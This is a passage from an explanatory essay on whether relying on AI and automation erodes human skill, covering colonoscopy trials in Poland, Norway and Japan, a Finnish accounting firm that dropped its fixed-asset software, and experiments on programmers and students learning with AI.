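Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Most of the doctors did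 worse than before, and only four did better.

### Other explanations for the fall

The trial randomly assigned days with and without AI, but only after the system had been introduced. No group of doctors worked through the winter without ever using AI, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have lowered the rate.

The share of men among the patients rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which should have raised the detection rate, while the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8 per cent of younger ones. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the result. But the researchers did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for an examination, so no adjustment could account for those patients' reasons.

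Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the fall. The workload may have grown less than these figures suggest, because they exclude the screening examinations that the extra ones replaced. A change in the kind of patient examined seems a more serious problem.

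The results on AI days add to that suspicion. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3 per cent), a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the autumn. The winter patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become so much less watchful that the AI only partly made up for it. The study does not show which explanation is right.

Zhou calls possible differences between the two groups of patients a major concern, and also points out that the study did not report withdrawal times. A doctor who pulls the camera back faster sees less of the lining. If the doctors did hurry, it could have been because the waiting room was full, which has nothing to do with AI, or because they had grown used to AI helping them spot polyps, which is the effect the researchers were looking for.

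The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the five women accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall, although they did about a quarter of the later examinations. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the best performers fell most, but it explains the fall in the average of all 19 doctors less well.

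Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of a fifth and about the same proportion as the main result. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.071) because the number varies more from patient to patient. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06 per examination. That is somewhat reassuring, but these growths were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

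### Lost attention or lost skill

A doctor with 28 years of experience is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors more likely lost a habit of searching, in the way that people in the experiments on automation complacency stopped watching their gauges within an hour. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI to look for polyps, and a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

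van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the study's title, offer a more favourable interpretation. Doctors who get reliable prompts may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the lining or working out which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. But a patient examined on a day without AI gets the worse search either way. The distinction matters more for recovery, since people can probably resume a habit much faster than they can rebuild a skill.

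Evidence of lost skill elsewhere in medicine is very limited. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning, and the Polish study was the review's only direct evidence that doctors get worse at working unaided. The review classes this evidence as a "signal", a term it uses for findings that come from single studies or from designs open to confounding. Other experiments in the review show that doctors follow wrong AI advice, even after training in AI literacy, but this is automation bias, which can occur without any loss of skill.

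The evidence for AI's benefits can be much stronger. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also describes, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. A hospital would have good reason to adopt such a system, but its radiologists would get much less practice reading scans. The trial's published outcomes do not include how well radiologists read scans without AI afterwards.

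### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial that ran at three Norwegian clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Six of the doctors had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both this trial and the Polish study, so they are not the work of rival research groups.

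The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national register uses this measure because doctors can record it without waiting for a laboratory to confirm which polyps are adenomas.

| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: experienced, any adenoma | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 25.3% (186 of 734) | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
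| Pedersen and colleagues: experienced, polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: less experienced, polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after using the AI as before, with an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six got worse and three got better. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards they showed neither a clear benefit nor a loss, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). Saridakis and colleagues contrast this finding with the Polish result.

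The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study, partly because it tested something different. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely, and for the experienced ones, an average of about four months separated the examinations with AI from those in the final phase. A lapse in attention could have disappeared by then. Pedersen and colleagues themselves suggest that the effect may be temporary.

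The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on AI too little to lose much skill. They found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to use it. Some doctors found the sound that accompanies each alert especially disturbing. The choice of measure may also have affected the result, because it counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, and an inattentive doctor may be most likely to miss smaller ones.

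The Polish and Norwegian results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. The lower end of the Norwegian confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish fall. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance could explain the difference.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation, because examinations with and without AI took place during the same period. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026),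 53 doctors took part.

The researchers tracked each group's results with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when doctors find adenomas more often than expected and falls when they find them less often. In examinations without AI, doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25 per cent continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. This is evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, and that improvement could hide a loss caused by AI. The Norwegian trial has the same problem, especially for its less experienced doctors, who did their final examinations an average of almost a year and a half after their first.

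The two later studies together make it unlikely that a few months of using AI does lasting damage to experienced doctors' skills. They don't show whether doctors search less carefully on days when a system they normally use is off. Budzyń and colleagues called the Polish study "hypothesis-generating" when replying to letters about it, and that description still seems right.

### The missing comparison

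None of these studies measured what the doctors would have found at the same time if they had never used AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, build their definition of the "skilling effect" on that comparison. For a group of doctors at time t, it is the average of

λₜ = Y(AI until t, none at t) − Y(no AI up to and including t)

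where Y is the outcome, such as whether the doctor finds an adenoma. The first term describes doctors who have been using AI and have just lost it. The second describes the same doctors, at the same moment, in a world where they never had it. A negative value means deskilling and a positive one means that using AI taught them something.

The six-point fall in Poland would equal the skilling effect only if nothing except the AI had changed. Suppose the winter patients had fewer adenomas, so that doctors who had never used AI would have found them in 25.4 per cent of examinations. The skilling effect would then be 22.4 − 25.4, or minus three points, and the difference in patients would account for the other three points of the fall.

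A loss of skill from using AI can also distort trials of whether AI helps. In Poland, AI looks about three percentage points better when compared with non-AI days in the same months (25.3 against 22.4 per cent), but about three points worse when compared with the months before AI (25.3 against 28.4). If AI caused the whole six-point fall in unaided detection, the first comparison overstates AI's benefit, because it measures AI against doctors whom AI has already made worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit in earlier trials. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the unaided group had used AI before.

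Common trial designs cannot measure the skilling effect. If a trial gives some doctors AI throughout and others none, no doctor goes from using AI to working without it. If it assigns AI patient by patient, every doctor soon has some experience of AI, so the trial has no comparison group of doctors who have never used it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use it.

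They propose a "stepped double wedge" design. A trial with five periods would randomly divide doctors into ten groups. One group would always use AI, one would never use it, four would start using it at different times, and four would begin with it and stop at different times. In each period after the first, researchers would compare the doctors who had just stopped with those who had not yet started. Both would be working in the same months, so a suspended screening programme would affect them equally. Researchers could also keep following the doctors who had stopped, to see how quickly they regained their skills.

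Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI. In the simplest version, half the doctors use AI only in the first period and the rest use it only in the second. Every doctor in the second period is therefore either using AI or has already used it, so researchers would have to add a group that never uses AI or assume that AI helps equally in both periods.

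### How many examinations it takes

Even a well-designed trial needs a lot of patients, because most examinations find no adenoma whether or not the doctor is paying attention. A standard formula gives the number of examinations needed in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / 0.06² ≈ 820

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80 per cent chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the fall. Detecting a fall of three points would require about 3,400 examinations per period. Allowing for differences between doctors would usually raise these numbers.

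The Polish study, with 795 and 648 examinations, was a little too small by this standard. The experienced Norwegian doctors did over 1,000 in each phase, which gave the trial almost a 90 per cent chance of detecting a six-point fall if there was one. A double-wedge trial would need many more doctors, because only a few stop using AI in any one period. If each doctor did 42 examinations per period, about the Polish average, the four groups that stop would need about 20 doctors in total to reach 820 examinations, so a trial with ten equal groups would need about 50.

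An individual doctor does too few examinations to detect a decline of this size reliably. With 42 examinations and a true rate of 28.4 per cent, the measured rate has a margin of about 14 points either way. The margin on the change between two such periods is about 19 points, more than three times the fall that the researchers reported. A doctor who had declined by six points would have about a one in ten chance of showing a statistically significant change. Collecting 820 examinations for each period would take that doctor nearly ten years in total.

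A clinic that reviews its doctors one at a time will therefore almost never detect a decline of this size, even if all of them have declined. It has to pool their results. It could also use a version of the seeded-error test, in which doctors review recorded examinations containing polyps that other doctors have already confirmed. This would let the clinic measure their attention without waiting for patients who have polyps. The test would miss part of the skill, since the doctors would not be steering the camera.

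### Training and monitoring

In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published recommendations for using AI. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, describes six statements, each supported by at least 90 per cent of specialists in an anonymous vote. The statements rest on expert opinion because the society found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally.

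The society wants doctors to have basic competence in standard endoscopy before they use AI, and to understand how the systems work and where they fail. It also recommends practical training with approved systems, and wants doctors to learn about automation bias and the opposite mistake of dismissing a system after seeing it err. 97 per cent agreed that training should teach doctors not to rely exclusively on AI for clinical decisions.

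It makes no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, because there is too little evidence. Never-skilling could occur during training. An editorial reported in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds the risk of "mis-skilling", in which doctors learn the system's mistakes as if they were correct. The Norwegian results are somewhat reassuring, but every doctor in that trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and three of the seven less experienced ones did 25 or fewer in the final phase.

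The society recommends that clinics track measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. The data from before AI is easy to neglect and impossible to collect later. During use, a single combined rate could look healthy while unaided performance fell, so van de Sande and colleagues want clinics to audit results with and without AI separately, which a clinic can't do if it uses AI for every patient. They also recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off.

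The society says clinics may consider withdrawing the AI if monitoring reveals a problem. It also suggests they might need a "washout period" without AI to judge its effect on the doctors' own ability. A washout period would show whether a loss lasts, but it could miss a lapse that occurs only while doctors still expect to have the AI the next day. Clinics would have to measure doctors' work on isolated days without AI to detect such a lapse, as the Polish centres did.

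## An accounting firm that removed its software

The Polish doctors knew they would soon have their AI back, but managers at a Finnish accounting firm permanently removed a program that its accountants had relied on for years. The accountants were still legally responsible for the work, though some no longer knew how to do it.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) revisited it with more interviews. The unnamed firm has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the accounts of other companies. The researchers found the case by chance in November 2016. They were asking the firm's staff about automation in general when three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling with a task the software used to do.

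The two papers differ on how long the firm used the software. The 2018 paper gives "over a decade", on a timeline that starts in 2005, while the 2023 paper gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. The 2023 paper's dates are probably better, because by then the researchers had done two more interviews with the team leader who introduced the software.

### Two values for one machine

The software handled fixed assets, which are things a company buys to use for years, such as vans and buildings. A company spreads the cost of a fixed asset over several years as a yearly expense called depreciation. Finnish companies calculate depreciation twice, once for their own books and once for tax. In their books they follow a plan, such as recording the same amount every year. For tax they can deduct up to 25 per cent of the remaining value of their machinery each year, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's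 *Purchase prices of assets, deducted fully or through depreciation*.

Suppose a company buys a machine for €10,000, plans to use it for ten years, and always claims the full tax deduction.

| End of year | Value in the books | Value for tax | Gap | Entry needed that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €9,000 | €7,500 | €1,500 | +€1,500 |
| 2 | €8,000 | €5,625 | €2,375 | +€875 |
| 3 | €7,000 | €4,219 | €2,781 | +€406 |
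| 4 | €6,000 | €3,164 | €2,836 | +€55 |
| 5 | €5,000 | €2,373 | €2,627 | −€209 |

To claim the larger tax deduction, the company must record the gap in an account called the depreciation difference. In the first year the accountant enters €1,000 of planned depreciation and €1,500 in this account, for a total deduction of €2,500. In the fifth year the gap starts to shrink, so the accountant starts reducing the account's balance. If the accountant forgets the entries in this account, the books and the tax calculation differ by €2,375 after two years, even though the planned depreciation looks normal.

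Real cases are harder. Tax law treats all of a company's machinery as a single pool, while the books may follow a separate plan for each machine, so accountants can't simply look up which machine caused a mismatch. Sometimes the planned write-off also exceeds the tax limit. If the company planned to use the machine for only four years, it would write off €2,500 a year, but in the second year it could deduct only €1,875. It would have to report the other €625 on a separate form and claim it in a later year. The law gives little practical guidance on matching the two sets of figures, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

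### Years of correct reports

Before the firm bought the software, its accountants did most of this by hand, which took a lot of time. Afterwards they entered the price of each asset and the method of depreciation, and the software calculated the rest. It made the entries for the depreciation difference, produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form, and prepared answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed. Errors had been frequent, but now the tax office rarely had reason to contact the firm.

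As a precaution, the firm made one accountant the software's "key user", who attended outside training and taught the others. But one accountant, whom the researchers call Amy, often stopped listening during the internal training because the software would apply any new rule anyway. The software could also explain how it had calculated a figure, but the accountants rarely opened the explanations. They also sent reports to the tax office without checking them properly, and one recalled copying the software's prepared answers to the tax office's questions without much thought.

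Amy had never done this work before the firm had the software, so hers was a case of never-skilling. Sue, another accountant, had worked at the firm for 15 years and had extensive experience with fixed assets, but she too felt unsure how to do the task once the software was gone.

### The missing entries

In 2015 the firm's managers decided to put all its accounting on one standard system. They had no complaint about the fixed-asset software, but they dropped it along with the main accounting system. The replacement had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and soon left, taking much of the remaining expertise.

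The loss of knowledge did damage even before the switch, because the accountants could not tell their managers everything the new system needed to do. According to the 2018 paper, the firm decided to leave out what people were calling a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that made the entries for the depreciation difference. People who no longer know how to do a job still need some of that knowledge to choose another system to do it.

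For some time, nobody made the entries. According to the 2023 paper, clients and the tax office began asking about mismatched balance sheets some months after the switch. In the 2018 paper, Sue recalled that the accountants noticed only after a year, and the researchers write that the entries had been missing for two years. The firm could not correct the accounts itself and had to hire consultants from the supplier whose software it had dropped.

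Clients received wrong accounts, and at least one asked how it could trust the firm's figures in future. An accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions if it had not corrected the errors. The researchers did not quantify the cost to clients.

### Two years of relearning

The accountants could still open old client files in the discontinued software, so they compared its past results with their own calculations. They copied its report into a spreadsheet and tried to reconstruct how it had calculated each figure. This was enough for the simpler cases. For the rest, they studied the manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and solved example cases together in workshops. The firm also required them to attend courses run by the Chamber of Commerce. They wrote their own instructions so that the knowledge would not depend on one person again.

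Some people at the firm still knew the work. The head of the accounting centre was highly skilled at it, and was surprised to hear accountants explain a figure in a tax report by saying it came from the software. Before the firm bought the software, the team leader had also understood the task well, though he later said that "our skills had eroded".

By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, though the researchers do not report that everyone had fully recovered. Relearning also took time from other work, and Sue, who used to handle fixed assets on the side, now spent most of her time on them.

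The firm was lucky that its supplier was still in business and willing to help, that the old files were available, and that other people in Finland still knew how to do the work. The accountants could also correct a wrong entry a year later, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had only minutes. The firm took back control of the work, but only after its clients had received wrong accounts.

The team leader was glad that the accountants understood their work again, but he still wanted automation because profit margins in outsourced accounting are thin. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the manager considers the software highly beneficial and blames complacency for the trouble. The firm later tried to automate the more repetitive parts of the task in its new system.

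### How reliance can feed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a pattern called "shifting the burden", which comes from the study of feedback in organisations. People can treat a recurring problem with a quick remedy or a slower one that addresses its cause. The quick remedy works, so they neglect the slower one until they can hardly use it.

The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* gives the example of an insurance branch that passes its most complicated claims to experts at head office. This is sensible because such claims are too rare to justify experts in every branch. But the best people in the branch want to work on difficult claims, so they move to head office or to a competitor. The branch then has to pass on more claims.

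At the accounting firm, the recurring problem was that fixed-asset work was difficult and tedious. The accountants could make it easier by practising until they were good at it, or they could let the software do it. The researchers describe a loop that favours the software:

1. The accountants rely on the software, which makes their work easier.
2. The software keeps working, so they become complacent.
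3. They follow its calculations less closely, put less effort into keeping up with the law, and check fewer reports.
4. Their skills fade, or never develop.
5. Doing the work by hand would now be harder than before, so they have more reason to rely on the software.

A second loop involved the managers. The software let the firm do more work with the same staff, and the managers saw no harm from it, so they had no obvious reason to spend time and money maintaining skills. Only the key user had to attend outside training, and nobody tested what the others knew. This gave the accountants even less reason to pay attention.

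The model's fifth step is its least convincing as an explanation of what happened at this firm. The accountants gave the software most of the work at the start, and while it was running they could not notice manual work getting harder. They noticed only in 2015, when they pleaded with managers to bring the automation back. Until then, their skills could have declined without their reliance growing much. The full loop seems more likely with a general-purpose AI assistant, because people can give it slightly more work each month.

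Accountants who read the software's explanations would have understood the task better. But the researchers conclude that the explanations also encouraged the accountants to rely on the software, because they knew they could look things up if they needed to. Explanations do little to preserve skill if people have no reason to read them.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models part of this argument mathematically. A worker who is less skilled than the AI can close at most a fraction φπ(1 − π) of the skill gap in one period, where π is the AI's reliability and φ is the rate of learning. When reliability rises from 90 to 99 per cent, π(1 − π) falls from 0.09 to about 0.01, so even a fully engaged worker learns about a ninth as fast. The model assumes that workers who are at least as skilled as the AI lose no skill, so it leaves out experts whose skills fade from disuse.

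### Why nobody noticed

The firm could see how many errors its reports contained, how often the tax office complained, and how long the work took. These figures measured the accountants and the software together, and they all improved. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, described the system as "too perfect" in an interview for *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* (Athow, 2025). The accountants were not worried either. Sue said there had been no danger because the software worked.

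The firm could have looked for signs of declining attention, such as how often accountants opened the explanations, attended training, or corrected a report before sending it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest using these signs to predict skill, which is difficult to measure directly, but they did not test how well this would work. An accountant who never corrects a report may have stopped checking, or may have checked carefully and found nothing wrong.

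Testing the accountants directly would have taken fairly little effort. Once a year, each accountant could have prepared one client's report by hand and compared it with the software's version, which was reliable enough to check their work against. An accountant who left out the depreciation difference would have discovered the gap in their knowledge before any client suffered. Managers could also have planted errors in finished reports to see whether the accountants caught them. Joona Ruissalo, another of the researchers, proposed similar measures to Athow, including training without automation and regular audits in which employees have to justify the system's output.

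### How far to trust the case

The study covers one firm and draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, three of whom worked elsewhere. Only four people had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Nobody tested their skills before, during or after the firm's use of the software. The researchers relied on people's memories and held the last interviews in 2020, five years after the switch. The accountants also wanted the software back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was without it.

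The errors are better evidence than the memories, because clients and the tax office noticed them independently. But a badly planned switch could explain some of them. The firm replaced its whole accounting system at once, left out an important function, and lost the accountant who knew most about it. Even a skilled accountant might have assumed that the new system was making the entries. Bad planning doesn't explain as easily why the firm needed outside consultants and two years of relearning, so the accountants probably did lack skills they should have had. It is impossible to tell from interviews how much they had lost and how much they had never learned.

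The researchers found this case because something had gone wrong, and firms rarely discuss such failures with outsiders. A firm that dropped similar software without trouble would have had little to tell them. The case therefore shows that hidden skill loss can happen in an office, but not how often it does. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggested comparing similar firms that had used the same software, including some that had since dropped it.

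The feedback model has less support than the story, because the researchers built it to fit these interviews. They later presented it to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it useful and recognised the problem. This makes the model more plausible, but agreement from four people is a weak test.

The firm may also have been right to automate and wrong only in how it stopped. If the managers had kept the software, or bought an equivalent, the accountants might never have needed the lost skills. But they were legally responsible for reports they could not check, and a supplier can raise its prices or close down.

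### Later evidence from office work

Accountants using generative AI also differ in how carefully they check it. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and medium-sized firms, as Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*. Accountants who used AI completed monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed records. Senior accountants tended to step in when the AI indicated low confidence, while junior accountants were more likely to accept its output anyway.

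This supports the part of the model in which people check less, but only for junior staff. Complacency does not seem inevitable for experienced people, at least when a system shows them where to look. The Finnish accountants had software that was almost never wrong, while 62 per cent of those in Choi and Xie's survey worried about AI errors. The study did not measure how well anyone worked without the AI, so it can't show whether the seniors will keep the knowledge they need to step in.

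There are signs of the same problem in recruitment. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters who used generative AI feared they could not do parts of their job without it, while others thought AI might help them develop new skills. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's use of AI over three rounds of questions, during which confidence in solving difficult problems unaided fell from 90.0 to 72.7 per cent. The paper interprets this as a loss of skill, but confidence is a poor measure of skill, and people may have begun comparing themselves with a better AI. If they had become less able, their falling confidence would at least have given some warning, which the Finnish accountants never had.

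Research on older office systems gives mixed results. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, develop a 1998 theory which predicts that auditors lose skill as they keep using software that helps them make decisions. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) cite evidence that restrictive audit software held back learning early in accountants' careers. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a study in which a company-wide business system did not deskill employees. Margondai and colleagues point out that worries about AI and deskilling conflict with a large body of evidence from previous technologies.

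The loop through managers has some experimental support. *Automation in the Wake of GenAI* (Gschwendt and Schilter, 2026) examines how firms change their training when generative AI automates some of the work. It separates training cuts made because firms needed fewer specialists from cuts made despite a continuing need for them. The second kind accounted for less than a third of the average reduction, but substantially more when AI automated a large share of the tasks. The managers' mistake in the Finnish case may therefore be most common where firms automate most heavily.

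## Programmers and students who learn with AI

At the Finnish accounting firm, Sue could recover what she had once known about fixed assets, but Amy had to learn the work from the beginning. Never-skilling is harder to undo than skill decay because the learner needs a teacher. If a whole generation of juniors misses this practice, fewer people will be able to teach the next generation or review what AI produces.

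Junior programmers have traditionally learned by writing simple code and fixing their mistakes. AI can now write that code, and employers have good reason to let it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study of developers at major software companies in which AI suggestions raised output by about 26 per cent, with larger gains for less experienced developers, who also have the most left to learn.

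Robotic surgery had a similar effect on trainees before generative AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes how it gave control of the procedure to the expert at a console, which left trainees with less to do. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to learn.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once, to complete two short tasks with it. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

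The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010), a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent, a slightly larger gap. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The groups differed most on debugging questions, where participants had to identify what was wrong with a piece of code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI) and had to fix them. Debugging is also the skill a reviewer needs most when AI writes the code, as it already does at the leading AI companies.

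The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
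| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

By a rough calculation, the 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that programmers can use AI and still learn. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions.

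More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the trial shows how experienced people learn something new rather than how beginners become programmers. The researchers had also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, and nobody needed Trio for their job, so letting the AI do the work was sensible, and many junior employees with a deadline are in a similar position.

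### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook, others also had an open chatbot, and the rest had a guided tutor. Both the chatbot and the tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers had given the tutor the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and the researchers had instructed it to offer hints without revealing the answer.

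The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the guided tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam, students who had practised with the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without AI.

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the margins of error. Students without AI averaged 32 out of 100 in the exam, so the 17 per cent loss was about five points, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten. The estimated loss with the tutor was 0.4 points, with a margin of about 2.5 either way. A loss as large as the chatbot's is therefore unlikely, but the very high practice scores with the tutor led to no measurable gain in what students could do alone.

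The students with the chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Like the Finnish accountants, they could not have been relied on to warn others of a loss of skill.

The chatbot also often made mistakes. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But its errors in reasoning made no clear difference to how students did on the matching exam problem, so Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main problem was that students used it as a crutch. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which should raise practice scores further but gives students no more reason to work through the problems themselves.

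### Giving up sooner

People may also stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 adults for three online experiments. In the first, some people solved 12 fraction problems with access to an AI assistant that already had the answers, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

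That comparison was biased against the AI group. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but the AI could solve those problems for anyone, so the rule removed weak participants mainly from the group without AI. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test beforehand. The gap shrank to six points (71 against 77 per cent), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was larger (76 against 89 per cent), and people who had used AI skipped more questions.

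The way people used AI mattered here too. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and these people later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had done about equally well in the test beforehand, so differences in ability are a less likely explanation. Motivation could still explain the gap, because everyone received the same payment whether they tried or not.

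Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, changed how much people used AI by deducting points for using it. Their 124 participants worked out the order of six objects from five clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each time participants asked the AI to reveal the correct position of one object, they lost a fraction of the point they earned for solving the puzzle.

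The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose in all three groups, by 1.95 for those without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help, and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order is consistent with help displacing learning, but even the difference between no AI and cheap help was weak evidence (one-sided p just under 0.10). The evidence is clearer that people who had cheap help were slower afterwards, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for those without AI, and were no more accurate.

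Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. This fits the results from the programmers, though again people chose how long to try before asking.

### When learners keep what they gain

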